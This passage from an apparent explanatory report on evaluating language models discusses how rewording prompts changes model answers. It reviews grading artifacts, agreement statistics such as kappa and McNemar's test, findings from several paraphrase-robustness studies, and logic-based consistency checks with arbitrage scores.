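The models in that study also had to return their answers in JSON, a format that other programs can read. Qwen2.5-7B produced valid JSON for 98.6% of items under the original instructions but only 31.2% under one paraphrase, yet it chose the same category for 94.1% of items. In one case, it still chose "Sports" but left out the brackets around a list. A grader that accepted only valid JSON would have reported a large drop in consistency, even though the model's judgments had barely changed. Formatting failures would matter to a company whose software needs valid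 JSON, but a test should score them separately.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier studies comes from graders of this kind. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using twelve templates that changed the instructions and answer format but not the content of the questions. One common way of grading ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Graded like this, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model read Gemma's written answers and checked them against the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the second method, which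 can't be right, since twelve scores spread over 17 points have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.)

The grader needs to accept different ways of writing the same answer, but it doesn't have to be a language model. For mathematics questions, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognised equivalent expressions, and its results were about as stable as the model grader's.

Hua and colleagues' results support a narrower conclusion than the one they draw, because a steady average can hide changes on individual questions. They had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The figure was 52% on a set of very difficult science questions. A change of template could therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one on nearly half of the difficult questions, though Hua and colleagues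 call the agreement high. These figures may understate how often answers changed, since a model that gave several different wrong answers counted as stable.

Replacing a rigid grader with a language model also introduces the kind of inconsistency that the test is meant to measure. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether model graders change their judgments when given reworded instructions. They used five models, twelve datasets and several kinds of grading task, each with the original instructions and four paraphrases. They report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if all judgments match and 0 if they match only as often as expected by chance.

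With unchanged instructions and a temperature close to zero, kappa was 0.89. With reworded instructions, it averaged 0.40 across the tasks and models in the study's main breakdown, though the study's summary gives 0.24. People who followed the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, even though that figure also includes differences between people. The model graders were most consistent when checking whether an answer followed from supplied evidence (0.69) and much less consistent when rating the overall quality of open-ended answers (0.28). This form of kappa counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5, so small shifts may account for some of the drop on rating scales. They can't explain the results for yes-or-no judgments about dialogue, where kappa averaged between 0.26 and 0.39.

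Rewording the grader's instructions sometimes changed which model ranked best. In a test that compared four models on reading-comprehension questions, 43.3% of rank positions changed from one paraphrase to another, but none changed in a test of open-ended dialogue. Models with nearly equal scores swap places easily, so these percentages depend partly on how far apart the models' scores were.

The two studies' findings are compatible because their graders had different tasks. Hua and colleagues gave their grader the correct answer, so it only had to decide whether the model's answer matched. They got nearly the same scores with a different grader model on one benchmark, but they didn't reword the grader's instructions. Subasic and colleagues often asked for a rating on a scale, which leaves more room for interpretation. In the dispatcher case, a grader should therefore answer a narrow question,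 such as "Does this text hold the dispatcher responsible, the driver, both or neither?", rather than rate how similar two verdicts are.

Similarity scores, which work poorly for checking variants, are also a poor guide to whether two verdicts agree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. The average similarity of the answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two accounts of the lorry crash that blame different people might well score high too. Jiang and colleagues also found that model graders match human ratings less well on answers that people disagree about, which may well include verdicts of blame.

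Random grading mistakes are easier to handle than systematic ones. If a grader misreads each yes-or-no answer with probability e, two identical answers will appear to differ with probability 2e(1 − e). With e = 5%, a perfectly consistent model appears to contradict itself 9.5% of the time. These mistakes also raise the repeat disagreement, so they largely cancel when the tester subtracts it. The remaining excess is (1 − 2e)²(p₁ − p₂)², so with e = 5%, an excess of 0.04 shrinks to about 0.032. The mistakes don't cancel this way if the grader makes more of them with one wording than another, as a strict JSON reader would have done with Qwen's answers. Reading a sample of answers from every wording by hand is the best protection against such uneven mistakes.

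It is less clear that combining several gradings helps. Subasic and colleagues found that judgments matched human ratings best when they kept only items on which more than half of the five instructions gave the same result. But this discards the difficult items, and discarding them would raise the match with human ratings anyway. When they kept every item and averaged the judgments only where there was no such majority, the method did worse than simple averaging on two of three datasets.

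Refusals and unreadable replies need their own category. In the basic test in *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) counted any reply that didn't begin with yes or no as wrong. About 30% of the replies from the two StableLM models didn't begin with either word, and the models scored about 38% and 39%, below the 51% they would have got by always answering no.

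### Seven scores for ten questions

Suppose a model answers ten yes-or-no questions, each asked in its original wording and in four rewordings. The five answers to each question form ten pairs to compare.

| Questions | Original wording | Four rewordings | Majority answer | Matching pairs per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Right | 4 right | Right | 10 of 10 |
| 5 and 6 | Right | 3 right, 1 wrong | Right | 6 of 10 |
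| 7 and 8 | Right | 1 right, 3 wrong | Wrong | 4 of 10 |
| 9 and 10 | Wrong | 3 right, 1 wrong | Right | 4 of 10 |

For questions 5 and 6, for example, the four right answers form six matching pairs, and the one wrong answer matches none of them. For questions 7 and 8, the two right answers form one matching pair, and the three wrong answers form three pairs.

| Score | Definition | Calculation | Result |
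|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | Share of questions right in the original wording | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Majority accuracy | Share of questions on which the most common answer is right | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Average accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 38 of 50 | 76% |
| Mismatch rate | Share of questions whose original answer differs from the majority answer | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Strict accuracy | Share of questions right in every wording | 4 of 10 | 40% |
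| Best-case accuracy | Share of questions right in at least one wording | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Pairwise agreement | Share of pairs of answers to the same question that match | 68 of 100 | 0.68 |

The original and majority answers differ on four questions, but their accuracy is equal because each is right on a different two of the four. Comparing only the two accuracy figures would therefore wrongly suggest that rewording made no difference.

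The mismatch rate counts those four questions but not the wrong answers to questions 5 and 6, because the majority answer to each still matches the original. The gap between best-case and strict accuracy does include them, and shows that the model was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on 60% of the questions.

The dispatcher case has no answer key, so only the mismatch rate and pairwise agreement are available. The mismatch rate suits a company that plans to use one wording and wants to know how often its choice of wording matters. Pairwise agreement treats all wordings alike, so it is better when customers will phrase the question in their own ways. Both are also affected by chance, so a tester should also compute them for repeated runs of a single wording.

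### The effect of accuracy and the number of variants

Strict accuracy falls as the tester adds variants, even if the model stays the same. If a model gets each wording right with probability 0.95 and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five wordings of a question right with probability 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. With ten wordings the figure is 0.60, and with twenty it is 0.36. Real mistakes tend to fall on the same difficult questions, which makes the drop smaller. If the model always failed the same 5% of questions, strict accuracy would stay at 95% however many variants there were. If it never failed more than one of a question's five wordings, strict accuracy would be 75%.

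If each of twelve templates independently changed a question's usual result only 5.3% of the time, about 52% of questions would keep that result under all twelve, which matches Hua and colleagues' figure. A user who tries one new template would then be much less likely to see a change than that figure suggests.

Best-case accuracy rises with more variants for the same reason. A model that guesses at random will get at least one of five answers right on 97% of yes-or-no questions. Neither score means much without the number of variants, and two studies can be compared fairly only if they used the same number. Pairwise agreement avoids this problem because each pair involves two answers, however many variants there are.

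Pairwise agreement depends on accuracy. Suppose a model is right on a share a of the questions under each of two wordings. Its two answers to a question can differ only if at least one is wrong, so agreement can't be lower than 2a − 1. At 95% accuracy, the two answers must match on at least 90% of the questions. If the questions are yes-or-no and mistakes under the two wordings are independent, they would match on 90.5%. At 60% accuracy, the lower limit is only 20%, and independent mistakes on yes-or-no questions would give 52%. A more accurate model will therefore usually look more consistent, even if its mistakes depend on the wording just as much.

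One way round this is to compare models with similar accuracy, or to look only at questions that a model sometimes gets wrong.

### Correcting for chance agreement

Another way is to subtract the agreement that would be expected anyway. Kappa does this with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Fleiss' version computes chance agreement by squaring the overall share of each kind of answer and adding the squares. If yes is the correct answer to half the questions in each row of the ten-question example, the model says yes exactly half the time. Chance agreement is then 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and κ = (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36.

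Kappa falls to 0.12 if the tester records the same fifty answers as right or wrong instead of yes or no. The model is right 76% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.76² + 0.24² = 0.635. The higher kappa shows that the model agrees with itself more often than it would by tossing a coin, and the lower one shows that most of this agreement follows from its accuracy. Hua and colleagues calculated kappa from right and wrong answers, and Subasic and colleagues from the judgments themselves, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

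Kappa can also be low when nearly all answers match. If a model blames the dispatcher in 95% of its answers, chance agreement is 0.905, and an observed agreement of 0.92 gives a kappa of only 0.16. This low score is useful if the model blames dispatchers regardless of the facts, but unfair if the dispatcher was to blame in nearly every case. Subasic and colleagues found that their graders gave identical judgments more often on yes-or-no tasks than on rating scales (32% against 14%), but kappa was lower on the yes-or-no tasks (0.21 against 0.28). It makes sense to report both raw agreement and kappa.

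### Testing whether a difference is real

Some differences between wordings will arise by luck, even after these corrections. McNemar's test compares two wordings across the same questions and looks only at the questions whose result changed. Let b be the number that went from right to wrong, and c the number that went from wrong to right. If neither wording is harder, changes in either direction are equally likely, and the test measures how lopsided they are:

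χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

If rewording 108 questions changes 12 answers from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, McNemar's statistic is 7.1. A split at least that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time if the two wordings were equally hard, so the new wording is probably harder. The 1.3% is an exact figure rather than an approximation, as it should be when so few answers change.

But if 20 questions change in each direction, the statistic is zero, even though the model has changed its result on 37% of the questions. Comparing the original answers with the majority answers in the ten-question example also gives zero, because two questions changed in each direction. McNemar's test can show that a wording lowers accuracy, but a non-significant result doesn't show that the answers stayed the same.

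Raganato and colleagues wrote 108 yes-or-no questions about geometric figures and put them to 24 models in four forms. One was the original, one spelled out how many sides each figure has, one replaced words such as "triangle" with invented ones such as "marmal", and one reversed the question. They left out pairs of forms on which a model's accuracy differed significantly. McNemar's test found no significant difference between the remaining forms, so they concluded that the models' behaviour was mostly invariant. They noted that two sets of answers can each be 50% accurate without matching anywhere, but McNemar's test wouldn't detect this. They could have detected it by comparing how often a model's answers changed between forms with how often they changed when the same form was run again.

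The test is more useful for detecting whether a wording shifts answers in one direction. If the tester records yes and no instead of right and wrong, the test can show whether adding "isn't she?" makes a model agree more often. To find out whether wording changes the answers in any direction, she can use a permutation test. She runs each wording several times, shuffles the wording labels among the answers to each question, and recalculates the excess disagreement. After a few thousand shuffles, she can see how large the excess tends to be when wording has no effect, and whether the real figure is unusually large.

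### Counting questions, not answers

Five answers to the same question carry less information about a model's accuracy than one answer to each of five questions, because a model tends to get a difficult question wrong in several wordings. The errors are therefore clustered by question. In the ten-question example, treating the fifty answers as independent gives average accuracy a standard error of 6.0 percentage points. A better method is to calculate the share of right answers for each question and then measure how much those ten shares vary, which gives a standard error of 7.8 points. Another is to repeatedly draw whole questions at random, with all their answers, and recalculate the score each time.

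The size of the correction depends on how similar the results for each question are. With m answers per question and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, if a model answers 200 questions in five wordings each, with ρ = 0.5 and an accuracy of 76%, the 1,000 answers give as much information as about 333 independent ones. The 95% margin of error is then 4.6 points instead of 2.6. If the model were perfectly consistent, the four rewordings of each question would repeat the original result and add no information about the model's accuracy.

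This also affects Raganato and colleagues' results. Each model answered 108 questions in four forms and three runs, giving 1,296 answers. Their margins of error, up to 2.72 points, match what 1,296 independent answers would give. If the answers were as stable as they concluded, a margin based on 108 questions, up to 9.4 points, would be more appropriate. GPT-4's overall accuracy of 72.3% would then be much harder to tell apart from that of models scoring around 60%.

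Clusters can also be larger than a single question. Fifty questions that vary the names and vehicles in one lorry crash scenario may all go wrong for the same reason, in which case the tester should resample whole scenarios. With a fixed budget, adding new questions is usually better than running the old ones many more times, as long as every wording gets the two runs needed to measure repeat disagreement.

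## Results when questions are reworded

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues used ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns covering 38 kinds of fact, and found that BERT and similar early models often contradicted themselves when a query was paraphrased. In 2024, Sclar and colleagues reported that changing only a prompt's formatting could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Hua and colleagues argue that rigid grading may explain part of such swings. More recent studies find that average accuracy changes much less, but that many answers to individual questions change.

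### Thirteen models on four benchmarks

Faghih and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested 13 models on samples from four benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. The questions in SimpleQA ask for short, often obscure facts, and those in TruthfulQA invite popular misconceptions. GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems, and MATH-500 contains harder math problems.

GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following a structural instruction, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as polite or casual. The researchers discarded any paraphrase that shared at least 80% of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the meaning was the same, and an entailment model checked whether each version entailed the other. Five people also judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark.

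Rewording typically changed average accuracy by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. But the mismatch rate reached 23%, and up to 47% of paraphrase sets received conflicting labels, such as one right answer and one wrong. These maximums come from small models (4 billion parameters or fewer). Results also varied by task, including for GPT-4.1, the strongest model on SimpleQA.

| GPT-4.1 | SimpleQA | GSM8K |
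|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 38.3% | 94.0% |
| Average accuracy | 37.4% | 89.7% |
| Majority accuracy | 38.4% | 93.6% |
| Mismatch rate | 13.9% | 3.1% |
| Strict accuracy | 25.0% | 70.0% |

On SimpleQA, the original and majority accuracies are almost identical, but the label changed on about one question in seven. Under majority scoring, GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of its originally correct answers and gained correct answers on 7.2% of the questions it had originally missed. Because it had missed more questions than it got right, these come to 4.3% and 4.4% of all questions and nearly cancel out. Memorisation of the benchmark's published wording could explain the losses but not the gains.

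For the other 5% or so of SimpleQA questions, responses changed between a wrong answer and no attempt, which the researchers labelled separately. For weak models, nearly all mismatches are of this kind. Qwen-3 with 1.7 billion parameters answered 1.1% of the SimpleQA questions correctly but had a mismatch rate of 21.8%, mostly because rewording affected whether it guessed or declined. A change from one wrong name to another doesn't count as a mismatch, so the SimpleQA figures miss some contradictions.

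The figures for conflicting labels are less reliable than the mismatch rates. In the main results, GPT-4.1 gave conflicting labels on 15% of the GSM8K sets. But it answered 94% of the original questions correctly and only 70% correctly in every wording, so at least 24% of the sets must contain both a right and a wrong answer. For the smallest Qwen-3 model on GSM8K, the main results give a rate of 47.6%, but the detailed breakdown implies about 65%.

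### How much of this is the paraphrases' fault

On GSM8K, all ten models and settings with an original accuracy of at least 94% fell to a strict accuracy between 67% and 74%, a large drop for school arithmetic. They ranged from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-4.1. These models could share a weakness, or some of the paraphrases could have changed the problem, which would make all of them fail.

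The human check makes this second explanation plausible. People disagreed with the filters on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs. Sets averaged more than eight paraphrases, so if each paraphrase had a 7.6% chance of being faulty, about half of the sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. One is enough to make a set fail on strict accuracy, but it rarely changes the majority answer.

Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K analysis with stricter filters. When GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase, agreement with human judgments rose to about 97.7%. Mismatch rates fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but rose slightly for the smallest Qwen-3 model, from 17.7% to 18.8%. The researchers conclude that their findings don't depend on the filter, and the gap between best-case and strict accuracy remained substantial. But faulty paraphrases seem to have caused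 a sizable part of the strongest models' measured inconsistency on arithmetic.

*FormInv* (2026), a study of mathematical statements, also audited an existing benchmark, MathCheck, and found incorrect paraphrases in 4 of 129 groups. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. In the study's own data, 47% of the automatically generated paraphrases that varied connecting words were incorrect. The audit cost less than $10 and flagged paraphrases on which most models failed. This method can't distinguish an incorrect paraphrase from one that is difficult for every model, so a person still has to read the flagged ones.

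### Reasoning before answering

Six of the 13 models in the Maryland study were Qwen-3 models of different sizes, and Faghih and colleagues ran each with and without a long chain of thought. Larger size and reasoning both lowered the mismatch rate, averaged over the four benchmarks. Reasoning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's mismatch rate on TruthfulQA from 15.7% to 8.0% and raised the 32-billion-parameter model's strict accuracy on MATH-500 from 76.7% to 93.6%.

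Reasoning made SimpleQA answers less stable at four of the six model sizes, including the three largest. At 32 billion parameters, the mismatch rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5%. Working step by step can help a model with a sum, but not with an obscure date it never learned. Reasoning also changed how often the models declined to answer. The 14-billion-parameter model declined 25% of the original questions without reasoning and 60% with it. If guessing and declining are often about equally likely, a small change of wording can change which one the model does. The runs with reasoning covered fewer questions, so the comparison isn't exact.

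### Models from 2026

*FormInv* tested nine models on whether mathematical statements were true or false. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is from 2026, while the newest models in the Maryland study are from 2025. The main test covers 50 theorems in a total of 366 versions. Repeating the same prompt at temperature zero produced almost no variation in the answers, so chance can't explain why they changed between wordings.

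OpenAI's o4-mini, an older reasoning model, was right on 96.4% of the versions but consistent on only 80% of the theorems. This is still slightly higher than its accuracy would predict if its mistakes were independent. With about seven versions per theorem, such a model would get every version right on about 76% of the theorems. DeepSeek R1 was less accurate, at 93.0%, but was consistent on 78% of the theorems, well above the 59% that independent mistakes would give, because its mistakes were concentrated on fewer theorems.

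Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested versions of GPT-5.4 on 350 families of five questions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but scored 60.3% on consistency. Some reformulations changed only the phrasing, for example by using the passive voice, while others added or moved negations. Gu and Chen attribute the inconsistency to the negations rather than to surface rephrasing. A model can therefore handle paraphrases well but still fail when a question's logical form changes. More capable models have appeared since, and they may do better.

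### Why InvariantBench's figures look contradictory

*InvariantBench*, presented by Wasi, Khan and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is a much larger test, with 1,200 problems across 16 tasks, each written in four equivalent forms. It reports results for 15 models. Changing the form lowered accuracy by only 1 to 5 points for strong models and by more than 10 for smaller ones. Yet most models were fully consistent on less than 5% of the problems, compared with more than 48% for the best systems and more than 98% for people.

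These figures partly describe different models, since the strong models had the small drops and most models had the rates below 5%. But a single model could have both. The drop is the difference between two averages, while full consistency most naturally means strict accuracy, the share of problems a model gets right in every form. Suppose a model gets 45% of the original problems right and 43% in each of the other three forms, and its mistakes are independent across forms. Its accuracy drops by 2 points, and it gets all four forms right on 0.45 × 0.43³ of the problems, or 3.6%.

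On the same reading, the models with the lowest consistency must also have been wrong fairly often. If a model's average accuracy over four forms is *a*, it must get all four right on at least a fraction 4*a* − 3 of the problems, so a model with 98% accuracy would be fully consistent on at least 92%. A model that is fully consistent on less than 5% can have an average accuracy of at most about 76%, or about 47% if its mistakes were independent. With independent mistakes, a score of 48% would correspond to an accuracy of about 83%. The accuracy would be lower if the mistakes clustered on the same problems.

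Wasi and colleagues conclude that high base accuracy substantially overestimates reasoning ability. The rates below 5% are weak support for this, because models that score so low can't have had high accuracy across the four forms. The human result is more informative, because people could hardly have been consistent on 98% of the problems if many variants had changed in meaning. Faulty variants are therefore a less likely explanation here than on GSM8K.

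### Synonyms and sentence structure

The Maryland paraphrases mix changes in vocabulary with changes in grammar. *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, by Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, tests the two separately on 23 models and three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, SQuAD has questions whose answers must be found in a passage, and AMEGA has clinical cases with written answers scored out of 50. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each question once with synonyms and once with a different sentence structure, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one.

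| Average loss | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the correct answer) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA (out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

The researchers conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of language, but their MMLU example suggests another explanation. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others, and the right answer is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changes this to "Ladder of necessities" and changes the wrong option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". The rewriting model was told to keep technical terms but replaced these anyway. A psychology student might also struggle with the new options, because the question partly tests whether she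 knows the theories' names.

The SQuAD results fit this explanation. The rewriting model had to leave the answer in the SQuAD passage unchanged, and synonyms lowered scores only slightly more than structural changes did. This isn't proof, because the tasks differ in other ways, but part of the large drop on MMLU probably came from questions that had become harder or unclear.

Rankings were more stable than scores. Kostić and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the order stays the same, to compare the models' rankings before and after rewording. It was 0.98 or more on MMLU and between 0.87 and 0.93 on the other two benchmarks. On SQuAD, synonyms moved GPT-4.1-Nano from eighth place to twelfth. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested about 265,000 paraphrases and also found fairly stable rankings but significantly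 lower scores. A company can therefore use a benchmark to choose between two models whose scores are far apart, but neither model may match its published score on customers' own wordings.

### Medicine, other languages and agents

Training a model on medical text doesn't reliably make its medical answers more stable. Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models on their checked clinical variants, comparing medical models with general ones of the same family and size. Several medical models were among the most stable, but strong general models did about as well, and the effect of specialisation varied from model to model. Changes in a model's confidence were only weakly related to changes in its answer, so a doctor can't rely on steady confidence as a sign that the diagnosis would stay the same if the patient were described differently.

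In *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, Campese and Lauriola tested 11 models in English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese. They had other models write variants of 1,000 factual questions in each language. About 95% of the 150 English and 150 Italian variants checked by hand were equivalent. Their main score is the average similarity between the answers, but for the Qwen-3 models they also counted how many of nine variants each model answered correctly.

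The two measures give different results for Vietnamese. The largest Qwen-3 model was most consistent in Vietnamese when measured by similarity, with English just behind. But Vietnamese was among its three least consistent languages, along with Italian and German, when measured by the count of correct answers. Campese and Lauriola suggest that Vietnamese scores highly on similarity because its words don't change form for tense or number. If so, part of the apparent consistency comes from the language rather than from the model's knowledge. The count of correct answers is better evidence of whether a user would get the right fact.

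For an AI agent, which carries out tasks over several steps, one changed answer could lead to a series of different actions. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) tested seven models only on written science problems, though they present the study as evidence about agents. Each of the 19 problems appeared in eight versions, including an unchanged one. An answer counted as stable if its similarity to a reference solution changed by less than 0.05, which is a poor measure of whether the final answers agreed.

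Results were worst when the reworded version added a contrast with another scenario or a common misconception. De Zarzà and colleagues present this as a weakness shared by every model family, but they concede that such additions don't strictly preserve the meaning. A model that discussed the contrast would write a less similar solution even if it got the right answer. Testing agents properly would require rewording an instruction and comparing what the agent does, such as which files it changes or which payment it approves.

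### Are larger models more stable?

Faghih and colleagues found that larger Qwen-3 models were more stable on average. On GSM8K, the mismatch rate fell from 17.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 4.1% at 32 billion. Kostić and colleagues reject the idea that larger models are generally more stable. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost less performance when synonyms replaced the original words, but they lost more on MMLU, where the correlation between model size and performance loss was 0.84.

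Much of the MMLU correlation comes from models that had little accuracy to lose. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, scored 13.3% on the original questions, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so rewording could hardly make it worse. The study by Lunardi and colleagues has more extreme cases. Six of its 34 models scored almost the same as one another on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%. They were probably choosing the same option nearly every time, in which case no paraphrase could have affected them.

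It is fairer to measure the drop in accuracy as a share of the model's original accuracy above guessing. The figures below show this share for the synonym results on MMLU of a smaller and a larger model from each of four developers.

| Models | Original accuracy | Loss in points | Share of accuracy above 25% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B / 235B | 66.0% / 85.5% | 9.7 / 9.4 | 24% / 16% |
| Llama 8B / 70B | 62.8% / 80.4% | 8.1 / 9.3 | 21% / 17% |
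| Ministral 8B / Mistral Large | 61.7% / 80.0% | 7.6 / 9.4 | 21% / 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B / 27B | 57.2% / 76.5% | 5.7 / 9.5 | 18% / 18% |

In three of the four pairs, the larger model lost a smaller share, and in the fourth the shares were almost equal. The reversal on MMLU therefore comes largely from measuring losses in points rather than as shares. These are still net losses, so answers that changed in opposite directions can cancel out.

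The other evidence against an effect of size is weaker. Campese and Lauriola found that similarity rose with size from 4 to 80 billion parameters in the Qwen-3 family, then fell at 235 billion. Across all 11 models, the correlation between similarity and size was 0.42. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.60 to pass the usual 5% significance test, so this one could easily be due to chance. Only the correlation between similarity and accuracy in English, at 0.64, passed the test.

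De Zarzà and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3-30B was more stable than the 235-billion-parameter version, with 79.6% of its answers stable against 69.7%. Each model gave 152 answers on only 19 problems, so the difference is 15 answers. In the Hermes family, the larger model had the higher share of stable answers, 67.1% against 50.7%, but its average change was also larger, so when its answers did shift, they seem to have shifted further.

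Model size seems to affect consistency mainly because larger models tend to be more accurate. The Maryland results on GSM8K allow a rough check of this, because some models of very different sizes had similar accuracy.

| Model | Original accuracy | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B with reasoning | 84.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 84.9% | 10.6% |
| Qwen-3 4B with reasoning | 95.2% | 3.8% |
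| Qwen-3 32B without reasoning | 94.2% | 4.1% |

When two models were both about 84% accurate, the one 13 times larger had only a slightly lower mismatch rate. At about 95% accuracy, a model with eight times as many parameters had no lower mismatch rate than the smaller one. So for questions with a checkable answer, a model's accuracy on that kind of task is a better first guide to its stability than its size. A large model that often fails will probably be unstable too, unless it always fails in the same way.

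Opinion questions have no correct answers, so a larger model cannot answer them more accurately. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested five models on 200 such questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases, and required them to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to wording. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was consistent with itself but disagreed with the other models more often.

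Alhetelah and Ahmad attribute stability more to how developers train models and design their reasoning than to model size. They may be right, but a comparison of five models from five developers can't establish this, because the models differ in age and training as well as size, and some of the developers don't publish the size. Testing several sizes of one model on the same opinion questions, as the Maryland researchers did with facts and mathematics, would give a clearer answer.

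## Testing answers that logic ties together

A model that gives the same wrong answer to every wording of a question passes every paraphrase test. To catch the error, a tester can ask different questions whose answers constrain one another. Suppose a model answers yes to every wording of "Did the brakes fail?" and also to every wording of "Is it false that the brakes failed?" One of those answers must be wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing whether the brakes failed.

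Counting such contradictions over many pairs gives a minimum error rate without an answer key. If a model gives the same answer to a claim and its denial in 20% of pairs, one answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 10% of all its answers are wrong. The test can't identify which answers are wrong, and it misses any pair in which the model gets both answers wrong.

### Five rules

In the table, p(A) is the probability a model gives to claim A.

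| Relation | Rule | Sample questions | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The answers must be opposite | "Did the brakes fail?" "Is it false that the brakes failed?" | Yes to both, or no to both |
| Complementary probabilities | p(A) + p(not A) = 1 | How likely is it that the warning light was on? That it was off? | 0.70 and 0.45 |
| Conjunction | p(A and B) can't exceed p(A) or p(B), or fall below p(A) + p(B) − 1 | How likely is it that the dispatcher saw the warning? That she saw it and ignored it? | 0.60 and 0.75 |
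| Conditional probability | p(A) × p(B if A) = p(A and B) | How likely is it that she saw the warning? That she ignored it, if she saw it? That she saw it and ignored it? | 0.80, 0.50 and 0.60, because the last should be 0.40 |
| Reversed relation | If A came before B, then B did not come before A | "Did the warning come before the lorry left?" "Did the lorry leave before the warning came?" | Yes to both |

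Complementary statements must exclude each other and leave no third possibility. "The dispatcher is responsible" and "The driver is responsible" don't qualify, because both or neither could be responsible, so a model could sensibly give them probabilities of 0.70 and 0.45. Reversed relations need similar care. A model can correctly answer no to both "Did the warning come before the lorry left?" and "Did the lorry leave before the warning came?" if the two happened at the same moment, and some relations, such as working for the same firm, hold in both directions. Other tests use transitivity to link three or more moral choices, or reverse a comparison to see whether a model invents its reasons.

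### From a losing bet to a score

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.70 to "The warning light was on" and 0.45 to "The warning light was off". Treat each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true. Anyone who buys both bets pays 1.15 and gets back 1, because exactly one of the statements is true, so the buyer loses 0.15 whether the light was on or off. If the prices added up to 0.85, anyone who sold both bets would lose 0.15. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) examines models' probabilities in these terms.

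The guaranteed loss could serve as a score, but it would give very different mistakes the same score. Two answers that should add up to 1 are off by 0.10 if they are 0.50 and 0.60, and also if they are 0.89 and 0.01. In the second case, however, one answer implies that an event has an 11% chance and the other gives the same event a 1% chance.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a score that reflects this difference. The score is based on an imagined market that opens at the model's probabilities and lets a trader change them. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p₀ to p′ receives ln(p′/p₀) if the statement turns out true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p₀)) if it turns out false. Either amount can be negative. The arbitrage score is the largest profit a trader can guarantee by moving the prices to consistent values.

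In the example, the trader moves the price of "on" to q and the price of "off" to 1 − q. Her profit is

ln(q/0.70) + ln(q/0.55) if the light was on, and

ln((1 − q)/0.30) + ln((1 − q)/0.45) if it was off.

Raising q increases the first amount and lowers the second, so the guaranteed profit is highest where they are equal. That happens at q ≈ 0.628, where the trader makes about 0.024 either way. For any claim with probability a and denial with probability b, the same steps give

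V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The score is 0.010 for answers of 0.50 and 0.60, and 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, so 0.70 and 0.45 fail. Small inconsistencies score very low (about 0.0001 for 0.50 and 0.51). Testers can add up scores from different rules because every rule's score is a profit in the same unit.

### Consistency and forecast accuracy

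When a model gives a probability for an event years away, nobody can yet check its accuracy, so Paleka and colleagues asked whether the arbitrage score could substitute for that check. They tested eight models from 2024, with and without a chain of thought, on 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 written from news articles. The events had already happened, but only after the models' training data ended.

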